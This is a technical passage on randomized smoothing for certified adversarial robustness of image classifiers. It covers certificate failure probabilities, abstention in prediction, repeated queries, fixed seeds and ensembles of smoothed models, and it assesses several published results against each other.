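$\alpha$ limits the probability that a run issues a false certificate, not the share of issued certificates that are false. Suppose we want to certify 10,000 inputs at a fixed radius with $\alpha = 0.001$. If 100 are comfortably robust and the other 9,900 fall just short, each of the 9,900 has up to a 0.001 chance of getting a false certificate. We should then expect as many as 10 false certificates alongside 100 true ones, which would make about 9% of the certificates false.

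That example puts nearly every input just below the required radius, where errors are most likely. The risk falls quickly for inputs further below it. In the panda example, 90,000 votes give a false bound only if the true $p_A$ is below 0.8970. If it were 0.895, the chance of getting 90,000 votes or more would be about one in ten million. The theorem gives a radius of 0.627 for $p_A = 0.895$, compared with the certified 0.632. So when CERTIFY overstates a radius, it probably does so by a small amount.

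### Many inputs and repeated runs

Over 10,000 inputs with $\alpha = 0.001$, the expected number of false certificates is at most 10. If every run failed independently with probability exactly 0.001, the chance that all the certificates were true would be $0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about 0.005%. Claiming that a whole set of certificates is true therefore requires a much smaller $\alpha$ for each one.

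By the union bound, the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate chances, even if the runs are not independent. Setting $\alpha = 10^{-7}$ per input therefore keeps the chance of any failure across 10,000 inputs at or below 0.001. In the panda example, this $\alpha$ lowers the radius from 0.632 to 0.627.

Certified accuracy needs less protection, because a few false certificates hardly change an average. The published figures for smoothing count the certificates that CERTIFY issued, some of which may be false. Cohen and colleagues show how to correct for this. Let $a$ be the share of the $m$ test inputs on which CERTIFY returns the right class and a sufficient radius, and let $L = \log(1/\rho)/m$. Then with probability at least $1-\rho$ the true certified accuracy is no lower than

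$$\frac{a - \alpha - L/3 - \sqrt{2\alpha(1-\alpha)L}}{1-\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha$ and $\rho$ both 0.001, the correction lowers their result of 43% at radius 0.5 on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images to 42.8%, and their 49% on 500 ImageNet images to 48.0%. The ImageNet correction is larger mostly because there are fewer images.

Repeating a run until it succeeds makes a false certificate much more likely. Suppose a user needs a radius of 0.64 and the true radius is just below that. A single run wrongly certifies 0.64 with probability about 0.001. If the user discards each unsuccessful run and tries again, the chance of a false certificate reaches one half after 693 runs, and if the user never gives up, a false certificate is certain. Adding noisy copies whenever the bound falls short, and stopping as soon as it is high enough, causes the same kind of error.

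The remedy is to divide $\alpha$ among the runs in advance. A user who plans up to ten runs can give each one a failure probability of $\alpha/10$. If the number of runs is not fixed, the $j$-th run can have $\alpha/(j(j+1))$, because these amounts never total more than $\alpha$. Either way, the user has to count the unsuccessful runs, and someone who sees only the final certificate cannot check whether the user did so.

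### The ceiling on the radius

Even a perfect vote gives only a limited radius. If all $n$ copies receive the same class, the Clopper-Pearson equation reduces to $p^n = \alpha$, so the lower bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$ and the radius is

$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big).$$

For $n = 100{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, the bound is 0.999931. The true radius would be infinite if the base classifier assigned every possible noisy copy to the same class, but a sample of this size cannot rule out with enough confidence that it assigns about 7 copies in 100,000 to another class.

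No rule that uses only the votes can return a bound higher than $\alpha^{1/n}$ after a unanimous vote and still keep its failure probability to at most $\alpha$. Suppose a rule did return a higher bound. For a base classifier whose $p_A$ lay between $\alpha^{1/n}$ and that bound, the vote would be unanimous with probability greater than $\alpha$, and the bound would be invalid each time.

The table gives the ceiling for two failure probabilities. The last column shows the radius for an input that gets 90% of the votes.

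| Noisy copies $n$ | Ceiling at α = 0.001 | Ceiling at α = 10⁻⁹ | Radius with 90% of votes (σ = 0.5, α = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 2.04σ | 0.557 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 2.87σ | 0.614 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 3.53σ | 0.632 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 4.10σ | 0.638 |
| 10,000,000 | 4.83σ | 4.60σ | 0.640 |

For the input with 90% of the votes, almost all the benefit comes from the first 100,000 copies, since no sample can push the radius past 0.641. More copies matter most when the vote is close to unanimous, and there they help slowly. To reach a chosen radius $R$ with a unanimous vote, the certifier needs

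$$n = \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{-\log \Phi(R/\sigma)}$$

copies. At $\alpha = 0.001$ this is about 5,100 copies for a radius of $3\sigma$, 218,000 for $4\sigma$, 24 million for $5\sigma$ and 7 billion for $6\sigma$. Cohen and colleagues give about $10^5$ for $4\sigma$, which is right only as an order of magnitude. At the speed they reported for ImageNet, a radius of $5\sigma$ would take more than seven hours per image and $6\sigma$ about three months.

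A user can raise $\sigma$ instead, since the ceiling is proportional to it, but more noise makes the base classifier less accurate.

### Does the failure probability rule out security uses?

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) write in *LipNeXt* that smoothing methods typically keep the rate of false certificates below 0.1%, but that even this rate makes them unsuitable for security-critical applications "where certification guarantees must be absolute". Lowering the rate, they add, would require significantly more noisy images. They instead present networks with a small, known Lipschitz constant, which allows deterministic certificates.

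The formula for $n$ shows that the second point is overstated. The number of copies grows with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$, so reducing $\alpha$ a millionfold, from 0.001 to $10^{-9}$, requires only three times as many copies to keep the same ceiling. With no extra copies, the ceiling falls from $3.81\sigma$ to $3.53\sigma$, and the radius in the panda example falls from 0.632 to 0.625. Cohen and colleagues likewise varied $\alpha$ on ImageNet and found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to it.

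At $\alpha = 10^{-9}$, a service that certified a million inputs a day would expect at most one false certificate every 1,000 days. Even if an attacker submitted a million inputs, using each result to choose the next input, the chance of any false certificate would be at most 0.1%, provided the certifier drew fresh noise after receiving each input. At such small probabilities, other assumptions, such as the quality of the random numbers, may matter more.

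The first point by Hu and colleagues still holds for applications that require a failure probability of zero, because no finite sample provides that. For applications that could tolerate one in a billion, the failure probability is a weak reason to reject smoothing, and the computation that sampling requires is a better one. Hu and colleagues note that smoothing needs thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network per image, and that most researchers have therefore tested it on at most 1,000 images.

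### Getting the same guarantee from fewer samples

CERTIFY draws the full sample for every input, even when a few hundred noisy copies would be enough. Stopping early is unsafe with an ordinary confidence bound because each check of the votes is another chance for error, as when a run is repeated until it succeeds. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) solves this with confidence sequences. A confidence sequence gives a new interval after each draw, and with probability at least $1-\alpha$ all of the intervals contain the true value. The certifier can therefore check the votes after every draw and stop at any time.

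One way to construct such a sequence is to divide $\alpha$ among successive checks with the union bound. Another uses an imaginary bettor who, for each candidate value of $p_A$, starts with one unit of money and bets on the votes at odds that would be fair if the candidate were correct. If it is correct, the chance of the bettor ever reaching $1/\alpha$ units is at most $\alpha$. The certifier therefore rules out a candidate when the bettor reaches that level, which is 1,000 units for $\alpha = 0.001$.

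The table shows the average number of noisy copies needed to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image is certifiably robust at a given radius, compared with an earlier adaptive method by Horváth and co-authors (2022).

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horváth and co-authors | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
| Union-bound sequence | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
| Betting sequence | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |

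At radius 0.5, the betting method needs about a quarter as many copies, and the average time falls from 0.13 to 0.05 seconds. These figures are for a yes or no answer at one radius, which is easier than finding the largest radius that the votes support. Stopping early also cannot certify a radius above the limit set by the number of copies drawn.

The same work gives a confidence interval that is strictly stronger than Clopper-Pearson's. This is possible because votes come in whole numbers, so the actual failure probability of the Clopper-Pearson bound is usually a little below $\alpha$. With 100,000 copies the possible gain is small, since sampling reduces the radius by only 1.3% in the panda example.

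A certifier can obtain a larger radius by estimating the runner-up's probability $p_B$ instead of replacing it with $1 - \underline{p_A}$. It can then use the general formula for the radius, but several bounds must hold at once. Delattre and colleagues start from the standard solution, which computes a bound for each of the $c$ classes with failure probability $\alpha/c$ and relies on the union bound. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, $\alpha = 0.001$ gives a failure probability of $10^{-6}$ per class.

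Delattre and colleagues avoid dividing $\alpha$ so finely by using the first sample to sort the classes into groups. The leading class and the runner-up each form a group, and all remaining classes form a third. If this third group has more votes than the runner-up, the procedure takes classes out of it and treats them separately. The certifier then divides $\alpha$ by the number of groups, which can be as low as three.

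They also argue that two earlier papers, Voráček and Hein (2023) and Voráček (2024), divided $\alpha$ incorrectly, and that using $\alpha/2$ for each bound can make the failure probability larger than stated. This can happen if the same draws determine both the leading class and its bound, because any of the classes might then lead by luck.

But $\alpha/2$ per bound is enough if a separate sample has already fixed the leading class, as in CERTIFY. Only two bounds need to hold: the lower bound for that class and the upper bound for the true runner-up. The true runner-up is unknown, but the largest upper bound among the other classes is at least as high as the runner-up's, so it can be used instead. Both bounds then hold with probability at least $1-\alpha$, however many classes there are.

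With a large sample, the choice makes little difference. Suppose the leading class gets 60% of 100,000 votes and the runner-up 10%, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.001$. Dividing $\alpha$ by 2 gives a radius of 0.376, and dividing it by 1,000 gives 0.373.

### Guarantees averaged over inputs

Another way to save time is to accept a weaker guarantee. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the certificate for most inputs with a quick test, such as whether the model's highest class score exceeds a threshold. They choose the threshold using unlabelled inputs from the same source as future inputs. The resulting guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over inputs. The probability that the test approves an input whose prediction an attacker has changed is at most $\alpha$, where the probability is now also taken over the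 random draw of the input.

They tested this on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.05$. Ordinary smoothing with 2,000 noisy copies of each image certified 70.1% of the images. The faster test accepted 56.1% and needed 51 copies, 50 of them to choose the class by majority vote. A combined version, which ran the full certificate only when the faster test rejected an image, accepted 72.4% and needed 829 copies on average. The extra 2.3 percentage points are images that the faster test accepted but the full certificate would not have certified.

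The method accounts for attacks by setting a stricter limit on the error rate for clean inputs. In the version that draws one noisy copy of each calibration input, the limit is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha) - r/\sigma)$, the same shift as in the smoothing theorem. At a radius of $r = 0.14$, allowing a 5% error rate under attack means allowing only 2.7% on clean inputs. At a radius of 1.0, the clean limit would be 0.013%, and the system would need about 7,500 calibration inputs before it could approve anything. This helps explain why Zargarbashi and colleagues report good results mainly at small radii.

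The 5% is a share of all inputs, including those that the test rejects. If the test approves 56.1% of inputs, predictions could change for up to 8.9% of the approved ones without violating the guarantee. The 5% limit is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a system calibrated on one particular set may exceed it.

The errors may also be concentrated in a few classes. If the 1,000 ImageNet classes were equally common, the test could approve a changed prediction for every input in 50 of them and still meet its guarantee. CERTIFY instead limits the probability of a false certificate for each input separately, so the same limit applies to inputs from difficult classes.

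## Prediction by sampling: abstention, repeated queries and fixed seeds

A certificate describes the smoothed classifier $g$, but users get their answers from a program that estimates $g$'s vote from a new sample for each query. *Stochastic Security* (2020), which studies a defence of this form, notes that an average over random transformations is a fixed function of the input. The program's estimate of that average is still random, so it can return different classes for the same image.

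Suppose a certificate for a photograph $x$ is true, and an attacker submits an altered photograph $x'$ within the certified radius. Then $g(x') = g(x)$, but the program classifies $x'$ from a new sample and may not return that class.

### The PREDICT procedure

Cohen and colleagues use a separate procedure, PREDICT, to answer users.

1. Run $f$ on $n$ noisy copies of the input and count the votes for each class.
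2. Take the two highest counts, $n_A$ and $n_B$.
3. Compute the probability of a split at least as uneven as $n_A$ to $n_B$, in either direction, if each of these $n_A + n_B$ votes were a fair coin toss.
4. If this probability is at most $\alpha$, return the leading class. Otherwise abstain.

With probability at least $1-\alpha$, PREDICT either returns $g(x)$ or abstains. Suppose $\alpha = 0.001$ and 100 votes are divided between two classes. If both classes were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 66 to 34 would have a probability of 0.0018. This is above $\alpha$, so PREDICT abstains. At 67 to 33 the probability falls to 0.0009, and PREDICT returns the class with more votes.

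PREDICT can return a wrong class only if that class leads and its lead passes the test. The probability of this is the chance that a wrong class leads, multiplied by the chance that its lead then passes. A 2019 theorem by Hung and Fithian limits the second factor to $\alpha$, so the error rate is at most $\alpha$. In a near tie between two classes, the wrong class leads just under half the time, so the error rate is about $\alpha/2$.

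The test ignores votes for all other classes, so PREDICT can return a class with less than half the vote. If the leader has 47 votes, the runner-up has 18, and the remaining 35 are spread across other classes, PREDICT returns the leader. CERTIFY would abstain, because it requires a lower bound above one half on the leader's probability.

### A close vote

Suppose $f$ labels 51% of all possible noisy copies "panda" and 49% "gibbon", so $g$ returns "panda". In a sample of 100 copies, the number of panda votes averages 51, with a standard deviation of 5. A program that takes a plain majority and breaks ties with a coin toss therefore returns "gibbon" in about 42% of runs. The table compares this program with PREDICT at $\alpha = 0.001$.

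| Noisy copies | Plain majority is wrong | PREDICT is wrong | PREDICT abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42% | 0.02% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 0.004% | 99.6% |
| 10,000 | 2.3% | below 0.001% | 90% |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 8 billion | below 0.001% | 0.1% |

Abstention prevents nearly all the wrong answers, but with 100 copies PREDICT almost never returns a class for this image.

Votes this close are uncommon on ordinary photographs. On ImageNet, with $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, Cohen and colleagues found that PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. A prediction took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies and 15 seconds with 10,000. Using 10,000 copies instead of 100 raised the share of correct answers only from 65% to 69%, because $g$ misclassifies most of the images on which PREDICT abstained with 100 copies. Cohen and colleagues estimated $g$'s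 answers from a vote of 100,000 copies.

### Forcing an abstention

An attacker can make close votes common. Cohen and colleagues warn that a perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius may leave the leading class with just over half of the vote. The certificate still holds because $g$ returns the same class, but PREDICT will then abstain most of the time.

They suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the leading class keeps a chosen margin. The formula from the smoothing theorem shows how much radius this costs. If the leading class must keep a probability of at least $q$, the two-class radius becomes

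$$R_q = \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A}) - \Phi^{-1}(q)\big).$$

In the earlier panda example, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\underline{p_A} = 0.8970$, the certified radius was 0.632. With 1,000 copies, PREDICT answers about 99.9% of the time if the leading class has a probability of 0.6. The radius for that probability, $R_{0.6}$, is 0.506. With only 100 copies, the same reliability requires a probability of about 0.8, and the radius falls to 0.21. A system that needs an answer every time, such as a car reading a road sign, should use this smaller radius.

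### Asking again

Random answers also help an attacker who can submit the same image many times and needs only one mistake. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the Nag Factor in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. If each answer is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that $N$ answers are all correct is $p^N$. For $p = 0.9$, this is about 35% after 10 attempts and below 1% after 44.

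A program that reuses the same noise gives the same answer every time it receives the same input. Its first answer is no more likely to be correct than one computed with fresh noise, because the reused noise was also drawn at random, but repeating the query does not give an attacker another chance at a wrong answer.

Lucas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 images. They ran the base classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each test image, shuffled the results, and divided them into groups of size $n$. Each group's most common class served as one prediction, so $n = 100$ gave 1,000 predictions per image. From these they calculated how often an attacker would get at least one wrong answer by resubmitting the image. For the fixed-noise version they made one prediction per image. The random version was less robust than the fixed-noise version for every group size they tried.

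These predictions were plain majorities without abstention. As the close vote above shows, a plain majority of 100 copies can be very unreliable. A larger sample and PREDICT's test each reduce the error greatly. If PREDICT draws fresh noise after receiving each input, each query returns a class other than $g$'s with probability at most $\alpha$. As with certificates, setting $\alpha = 10^{-9}$ keeps the chance of any such error in a million queries to at most 0.1%.

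The stricter test requires only a slightly larger majority than one at $\alpha = 0.001$. With 10,000 copies, the leading class needs about 53.1% of a two-way vote instead of 51.7%. If the certificate has a failure probability of 0.001, the chance that any of a million attempts within the radius returns a class other than the certified one is at most 0.2%.

This reply works only if the application accepts an abstention as the final answer. Suppose the application instead reruns PREDICT after every abstention until it gets a class. In the 51% example with 100 copies, each run returns the right class about 0.09% of the time and the wrong one about 0.02% of the time, so nearly one in five of the final answers would be wrong.

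### Why randomness makes defences hard to test

When an attack on a random defence fails, the defence may be robust, or the noise may have kept the attack from finding a weakness. To try to tell which, Lucas and colleagues attacked random defences and versions of them with fixed noise. For smoothing, the two versions were about equally robust once each prediction used at least five noisy copies of the input. This suggests that the protection comes from combining the votes on these copies rather than from changing the noise between predictions.

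The result was less clear for DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a trained network called a diffusion model. Under attack, the original was 88% accurate, a version that always used the same noise was 67% accurate, and one that alternated between two noise patterns was 83% accurate. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the deterministic denoising. The 21-point gap between the original and the version with fixed noise could be real protection, or the changing noise could have hampered the attack and made the 88% too high.

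*Stochastic Security* recommends averaging over enough random transformations to approximate the ideal classifier before counting an attack as successful. Earlier evaluations typically used only 10 to 30. The paper's approach treats a mistake in one noisy vote as a measurement error, whereas Lucas and colleagues treat it as a successful attack. The first approach is right for testing $g$, and the second for testing a deployed program that returns the result of a single vote.

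*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) studies defences that randomly transform an image, for example by rotating it, before classifying it. Evaluators had broken five such defences with attacks that averaged over many random transformations. The paper shows that the averaging was unnecessary, because standard attacks run with smaller steps or for longer succeeded on at least 96% of images against each defence.

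They also found that these defences protect less as the model learns to handle the transformations. Their simplest model takes a single number as input, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean $-1$ for one class and $1$ for the other. The classifier returns the sign of the input. The defence adds noise with mean 1, and the attacker can shift the input by a fixed amount.

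If the noise also has standard deviation 1 and the shift is 0.5, the undefended classifier keeps 82% of its correct answers under attack. The defence raises this to 86% but lowers ordinary accuracy from 84% to 71%. The share of all inputs classified correctly both before and after the attack therefore falls from 69% to 61%. Retraining recovers some accuracy but lowers the share of correct answers kept under attack from 86% to 84%, and a majority vote over many noise values then reproduces the undefended classifier.

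That last step does not show that smoothing is useless, because the classifier in this model is linear. Smoothing never changes a two-class linear classifier, but for a neural network $g$ generally differs from $f$. Gao and colleagues treat smoothing separately and consider it still effective for certifying a decision. They also accept that random transformations can hinder an attacker who has little knowledge of the defence and few queries. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) still lists random pre-processing among the defences against attackers who can only query a model, but notes that it may reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

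### When a deterministic classifier does as well

*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) also makes a theoretical case for randomness. It models attack and defence as a game and proves that the game has no equilibrium if both sides use deterministic strategies. An ensemble that picks one of its models at random can do better against attacks than any of those models alone. If two models each have a weakness near an image, but no single perturbation fools both, an attacker who gets one attempt has to guess which model will run.

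*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which every linear classifier has an error rate of at least 1/3 under attack, while picking one of two at random with equal probability lowers it to 1/4. The paper also proves that with two classes, for any random classifier, some deterministic classifier does at least as well. That deterministic classifier may lie outside the original set, as a weighted vote of two linear classifiers does.

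To see why, let $h(x)$ be the probability that the random classifier returns class 1. For each threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, define a deterministic classifier that returns class 1 when $h(x) > t$. Consider an input whose true class is 0, and suppose the attacker can raise $h$ to at most 0.3. Under attack, the random classifier errs with probability 0.3, and the attacker can fool exactly the deterministic classifiers with thresholds below 0.3. The same reasoning works for class 1. Averaged over all thresholds, the deterministic classifiers therefore have the same error rate under attack as the random one, so at least one of them is no worse.

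When the randomness is noise added to the input, each of these deterministic classifiers is a smoothed classifier with a threshold of $t$ instead of one half. The theorem is therefore a reason to prefer smoothing to running the network on a single noisy copy, though the best threshold need not be one half. The theorem assumes exact values of $h(x)$, which software cannot compute for a neural network, so the proof shows that a suitable deterministic classifier exists but does not provide a way to run it.

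The result does not extend to more than two classes. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues cite an example in which a random classifier beats every deterministic one. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) uses graph theory to study the multiclass case.

Combining models deterministically can also reduce robustness. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proves that a random choice among models is never less robust than the worst of them, and constructs an averaged ensemble that is less robust than any of its members. In all these comparisons, the attacker gets one attempt per input, so the results do not contradict the Nag Factor.

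### What a fixed seed does to the certificate

Resetting the random number generator's seed before every prediction gives the same noise values $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_n$ each time. The program then computes a deterministic classifier that returns the majority class among $f(x+\varepsilon_1), \dots, f(x+\varepsilon_n)$. This classifier is different from $g$, and the smoothing theorem does not apply to it.

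Lucas and colleagues point out that fixing the seed invalidates the certificate, because an attacker who knows the seed can search for a perturbation that works against those particular noise values. In their experiments, such an attacker did no better than one facing fresh noise, provided each prediction used at least five copies. However, they tested only one attack, and a certificate has to cover all of them.

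A constructed example shows how the fixed vote can fail. Choose a perturbation $\delta$ and let $f$ return "panda" everywhere except inside $n$ tiny balls centred at $x + \delta + \varepsilon_i$, where it returns "gibbon". The balls contain a negligible share of the Gaussian noise, so $g$ returns "panda" for every input. The fixed vote at $x$ is also unanimous for "panda", and CERTIFY would return the largest radius it can. But at $x+\delta$ every noisy copy is at the centre of a ball, so the fixed vote is unanimous for "gibbon". A trained network is very unlikely to behave this way, but the smoothing theorem holds for every base classifier, and this example rules out any equally general theorem for the fixed vote.

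The fixed vote probably agrees with $g$ at any one input, provided that $f$ and the input are both chosen before the noise values. In the 51% example with 100,000 copies, the chance of disagreement is about one in 8 billion. But a certificate has to cover all of the infinitely many points in the ball, including the one an attacker picks after studying the noise.

Restricting the inputs to 8-bit colour images of 224 by 224 pixels leaves about $10^{362{,}500}$ possible inputs, a finite number that the union bound can cover. If the leading class has a probability of at least 0.6, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that $n$ copies give a wrong majority to $e^{-0.02n}$. About 42 million fixed noise values would therefore be enough for the vote to agree with $g$ on every image that meets this condition, with probability 99.9% over the choice of seed. At the speed Cohen and colleagues reported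 for PREDICT, a single prediction would take over 17 hours. The guarantee would also still be probabilistic, because there is a small chance of choosing a seed that gives the same wrong answers every time.

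## Averaging several models under noise

A smoothed classifier can also use several trained models. It runs all $K$ models on each noisy copy of the input, averages their class scores, and counts one vote for the class with the highest average. The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, including this averaged one, so CERTIFY works without changes.

The failure probability $\alpha$ stays the same too. CERTIFY still estimates $p_A$, the leading class's share of the vote, from $n$ noisy copies, with the same ceiling on the radius. Averaging helps only if it raises $p_A$, and every noisy copy now takes $K$ model runs instead of one.

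### Why averaging raises the vote

*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) explains why averaging tends to raise $p_A$. The argument concerns the margin, the leading class's score minus another class's score. A noisy copy counts toward the leading class if its margins over all other classes are positive.

Each model's margin has two parts: its value on the clean image, which differs from one training run to the next, and the change due to the noise. Horváth and colleagues assume that the two parts are independent and that the second averages to zero. The same calculation applies to both. If a part has variance $v$ in every model and correlation $\zeta$ between any two models, its variance in the average of $K$ models is

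$$\frac{1}{K^2}\big(Kv + K(K-1)\,\zeta v\big) = v\,\frac{1+\zeta(K-1)}{K}.$$

For uncorrelated models this is $v/K$, and for perfectly correlated models it is still $v$. For correlations in between, it falls towards $\zeta v$ as $K$ grows, but never below it.

After training, only the noise part still varies, so it determines $p_A$. If there are two classes and the margin is normally distributed with mean $m$ and variance $v$, then $p_A = \Phi(m/\sqrt{v})$ and the certified radius is $\sigma m/\sqrt{v}$. Averaging $K$ models with the same mean margin multiplies the radius by $\sqrt{K/(1+\zeta(K-1))}$. This factor cannot exceed $1/\sqrt{\zeta}$.

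The table applies this to the panda example, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.9$ for each model alone. It gives the radius for exact values of $p_A$.

| Correlation ζ | 1 model | 3 models | 10 models | 50 models | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.641 | 0.938 | 1.211 | 1.379 | 1.433 |
| 0.5 | 0.641 | 0.785 | 0.864 | 0.897 | 0.906 |
| 0.9 | 0.641 | 0.663 | 0.672 | 0.675 | 0.675 |

At a correlation of 0.5, ten models raise $p_A$ from 0.9 to 0.958, and no number of models can raise it above 0.965.

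The certificate does not depend on the bell curve assumption, because CERTIFY counts actual votes. Horváth and colleagues also use Chebyshev's inequality to derive a lower bound on $p_A$ that holds for any distribution, but it is loose. In the panda example, the bound is only 0.39 for one model and 0.67 for ten models with a correlation of 0.5.

Lower variance hurts when the mean margin is negative. If the correct class gets 40% of a two-way vote from each model, averaging ten such models with a correlation of 0.5 lowers its share to 37%.

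### More models or more samples

Horváth and colleagues estimated the model's parameters for one image, using 20-layer networks and $\sigma = 0.25$. Using 50 networks instead of one raised the expected certified radius by 191%. Increasing the number of noisy copies for a single network from 1,000 to 50,000 raised it by only 28%. Extra copies bring the lower bound closer to $p_A$ but don't change $p_A$ itself, which extra models can raise.

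Gains over whole test sets were much smaller. The table shows the average certified radius over 500 images, counting misclassified images as zero. The CIFAR-10 ensembles have ten models with $\sigma = 0.5$, and the ImageNet ensembles have three with $\sigma = 1.0$. Consistency training penalises predictions that vary between noisy copies of an image, and SmoothAdv trains on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier.

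| Data and training | One model | Ensemble | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise only | 0.535 | 0.648 | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency | 0.708 | 0.756 | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv | 0.707 | 0.730 | 3% |
| ImageNet, noise only | 0.875 | 0.968 | 11% |
| ImageNet, Consistency | 1.022 | 1.108 | 8% |
| ImageNet, SmoothAdv | 1.011 | 1.065 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 5% to 21%, which leaves out the 3% for SmoothAdv on CIFAR-10. Models trained only with noise gain the most, perhaps because the other two methods already make the votes more consistent.

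Three to five models gave most of the improvement, as the formula predicts. With a correlation of 0.5, five models achieve 70% of the largest possible gain in radius. Small models can also be a good use of computation. Three 20-layer networks trained with noise outperformed one 110-layer network, though together they had 47% as many parameters.

Horváth and colleagues also compared an ensemble with a single model that used the same total number of runs. The single model did better only at radii larger than the ensemble could certify. The ensemble's maximum radius was lower because it used fewer noisy copies.

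To reduce computation, Horváth and colleagues certify a radius chosen in advance, in stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 new noisy copies. After each stage, the certifier issues the certificate, stops if success looks unlikely, or continues. Each stage is allowed a failure probability of $\alpha/4$. The last stage uses 120,000 copies instead of 100,000 because this stricter test needs about 20% more copies to reach the same maximum radius.

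If the first few models agree on a noisy copy, the software averages only those and skips the rest. This shortcut does not weaken the guarantee, because the shortened procedure is still a fixed base classifier. With ten 110-layer networks, stopping when the first two agreed kept 81% of the ensemble's gain in average radius and cut certification time by a factor of 3.25.

The staged procedure needed up to 55 times fewer noisy copies for an ensemble of ten models, but only about 6 times fewer at a radius of 1.5 with $\sigma = 0.5$. For a single model, it needed up to 34 times fewer. At the radius with the largest savings, ten models with both shortcuts still took about five times as long as one model with staged sampling.

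### Weighted and mixed ensembles

Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing*, extend the variance argument to models trained by different methods and to unequal weights. Suppose two models' margins over one rival class have variances $v_1$ and $v_2$ and covariance $c$. If the first model has weight $w$, the average has variance

$$w^2 v_1 + 2w(1-w)\,c + (1-w)^2 v_2,$$

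which is smallest at $w = (v_2 - c)/(v_1 + v_2 - 2c)$ if that value lies between 0 and 1. For $v_1 = 1$, $v_2 = 2$ and $c = 0.5$, the best weight is 0.75 and gives a variance of 0.875, compared with 1.0 for equal weights. The formula printed in the paper has the wrong sign on the covariance terms. It would give a weight of 0.625 and a variance of 0.906.

The gain in practice was small. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.25$, one model had an average certified radius of 0.554 and took 8.9 seconds to certify an image. Two models with equal weights reached 0.572 in 18.0 seconds, and optimised weights reached 0.576 in 26.3 seconds. Yang and co-authors' earlier max-margin ensemble, whose weights also depend on the input, reached 0.567 in 19.6 seconds.

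Weights that depend on the input can also undermine the certificate. The smoothing theorem requires the same base classifier at $x$ and at $x+\delta$. If an ensemble computes its weights from noisy copies of $x$ and is then certified, the certificate covers only the classifier with those weights. An attacker's input $x+\delta$ would produce different weights and therefore a different classifier. Weights fixed in advance avoid this problem, as do weights that the base classifier computes separately for each noisy copy.

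Liu and colleagues argue that averaging can fail when the largest covariance between models exceeds the largest variance of any one model. This condition is impossible, because the covariance of two quantities never exceeds the larger of their variances. Averaging two models can still do worse than using the better one alone if the other's variance is high enough. For variances $v_1 = 1$ and $v_2 = 4$ and covariance $c = 1$, equal weights give a variance of 1.75, and the best choice is to use the first model alone.

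Their CIFAR-10 experiments at $\sigma = 0.5$ include such cases. A single model trained with AdvMacer, their own method, had an average radius of 0.742, and an ensemble of three had 0.772. Replacing two of the three with SmoothAdv models raised the radius to 0.783, but replacing them with models trained by MACER, an older method, lowered it to 0.723. At $\sigma = 0.25$, even the mixture with SmoothAdv did worse than three AdvMacer models, with a radius of 0.572 compared with 0.583.

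### CEAR

In *CEAR*, Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) try to make the models differ more by training each of five networks with a different amount of noise. The networks learn from a teacher network's class probabilities, smoothed with a different setting for each network. One version of CEAR weights the networks by their certified accuracy on separate validation images. Another combines their class probabilities with a geometric median, which limits the influence of a single outlying network. CEAR then estimates the ensemble's vote by sampling and applies the same theorem as Cohen and colleagues.

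Sadig and colleagues compare CEAR with a single smoothed network and with SWEEN, a 2020 method that learns the ensemble's weights from training data. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 1.0$ and radius 1.0, the single network reached 11% certified accuracy, SWEEN 16% and weighted CEAR 20%. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, the figures at $\sigma = 0.25$ and radius 0.5 were 9%, 9% and 17%.

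Some of this gain may come from a weak baseline. Cohen and colleagues reported 22% for a single 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 1.0$ and radius 1.0, more than CEAR's 20%. CEAR did better at lower noise, where its best variant certified 51% at $\sigma = 0.25$ and radius 0.5, compared with 42% for Cohen and colleagues. That variant used the geometric median and the same training noise for every network, so varying the noise does not explain its result. The comparison across papers is rough because Sadig and colleagues do not state their number of noisy copies or their $\alpha$.

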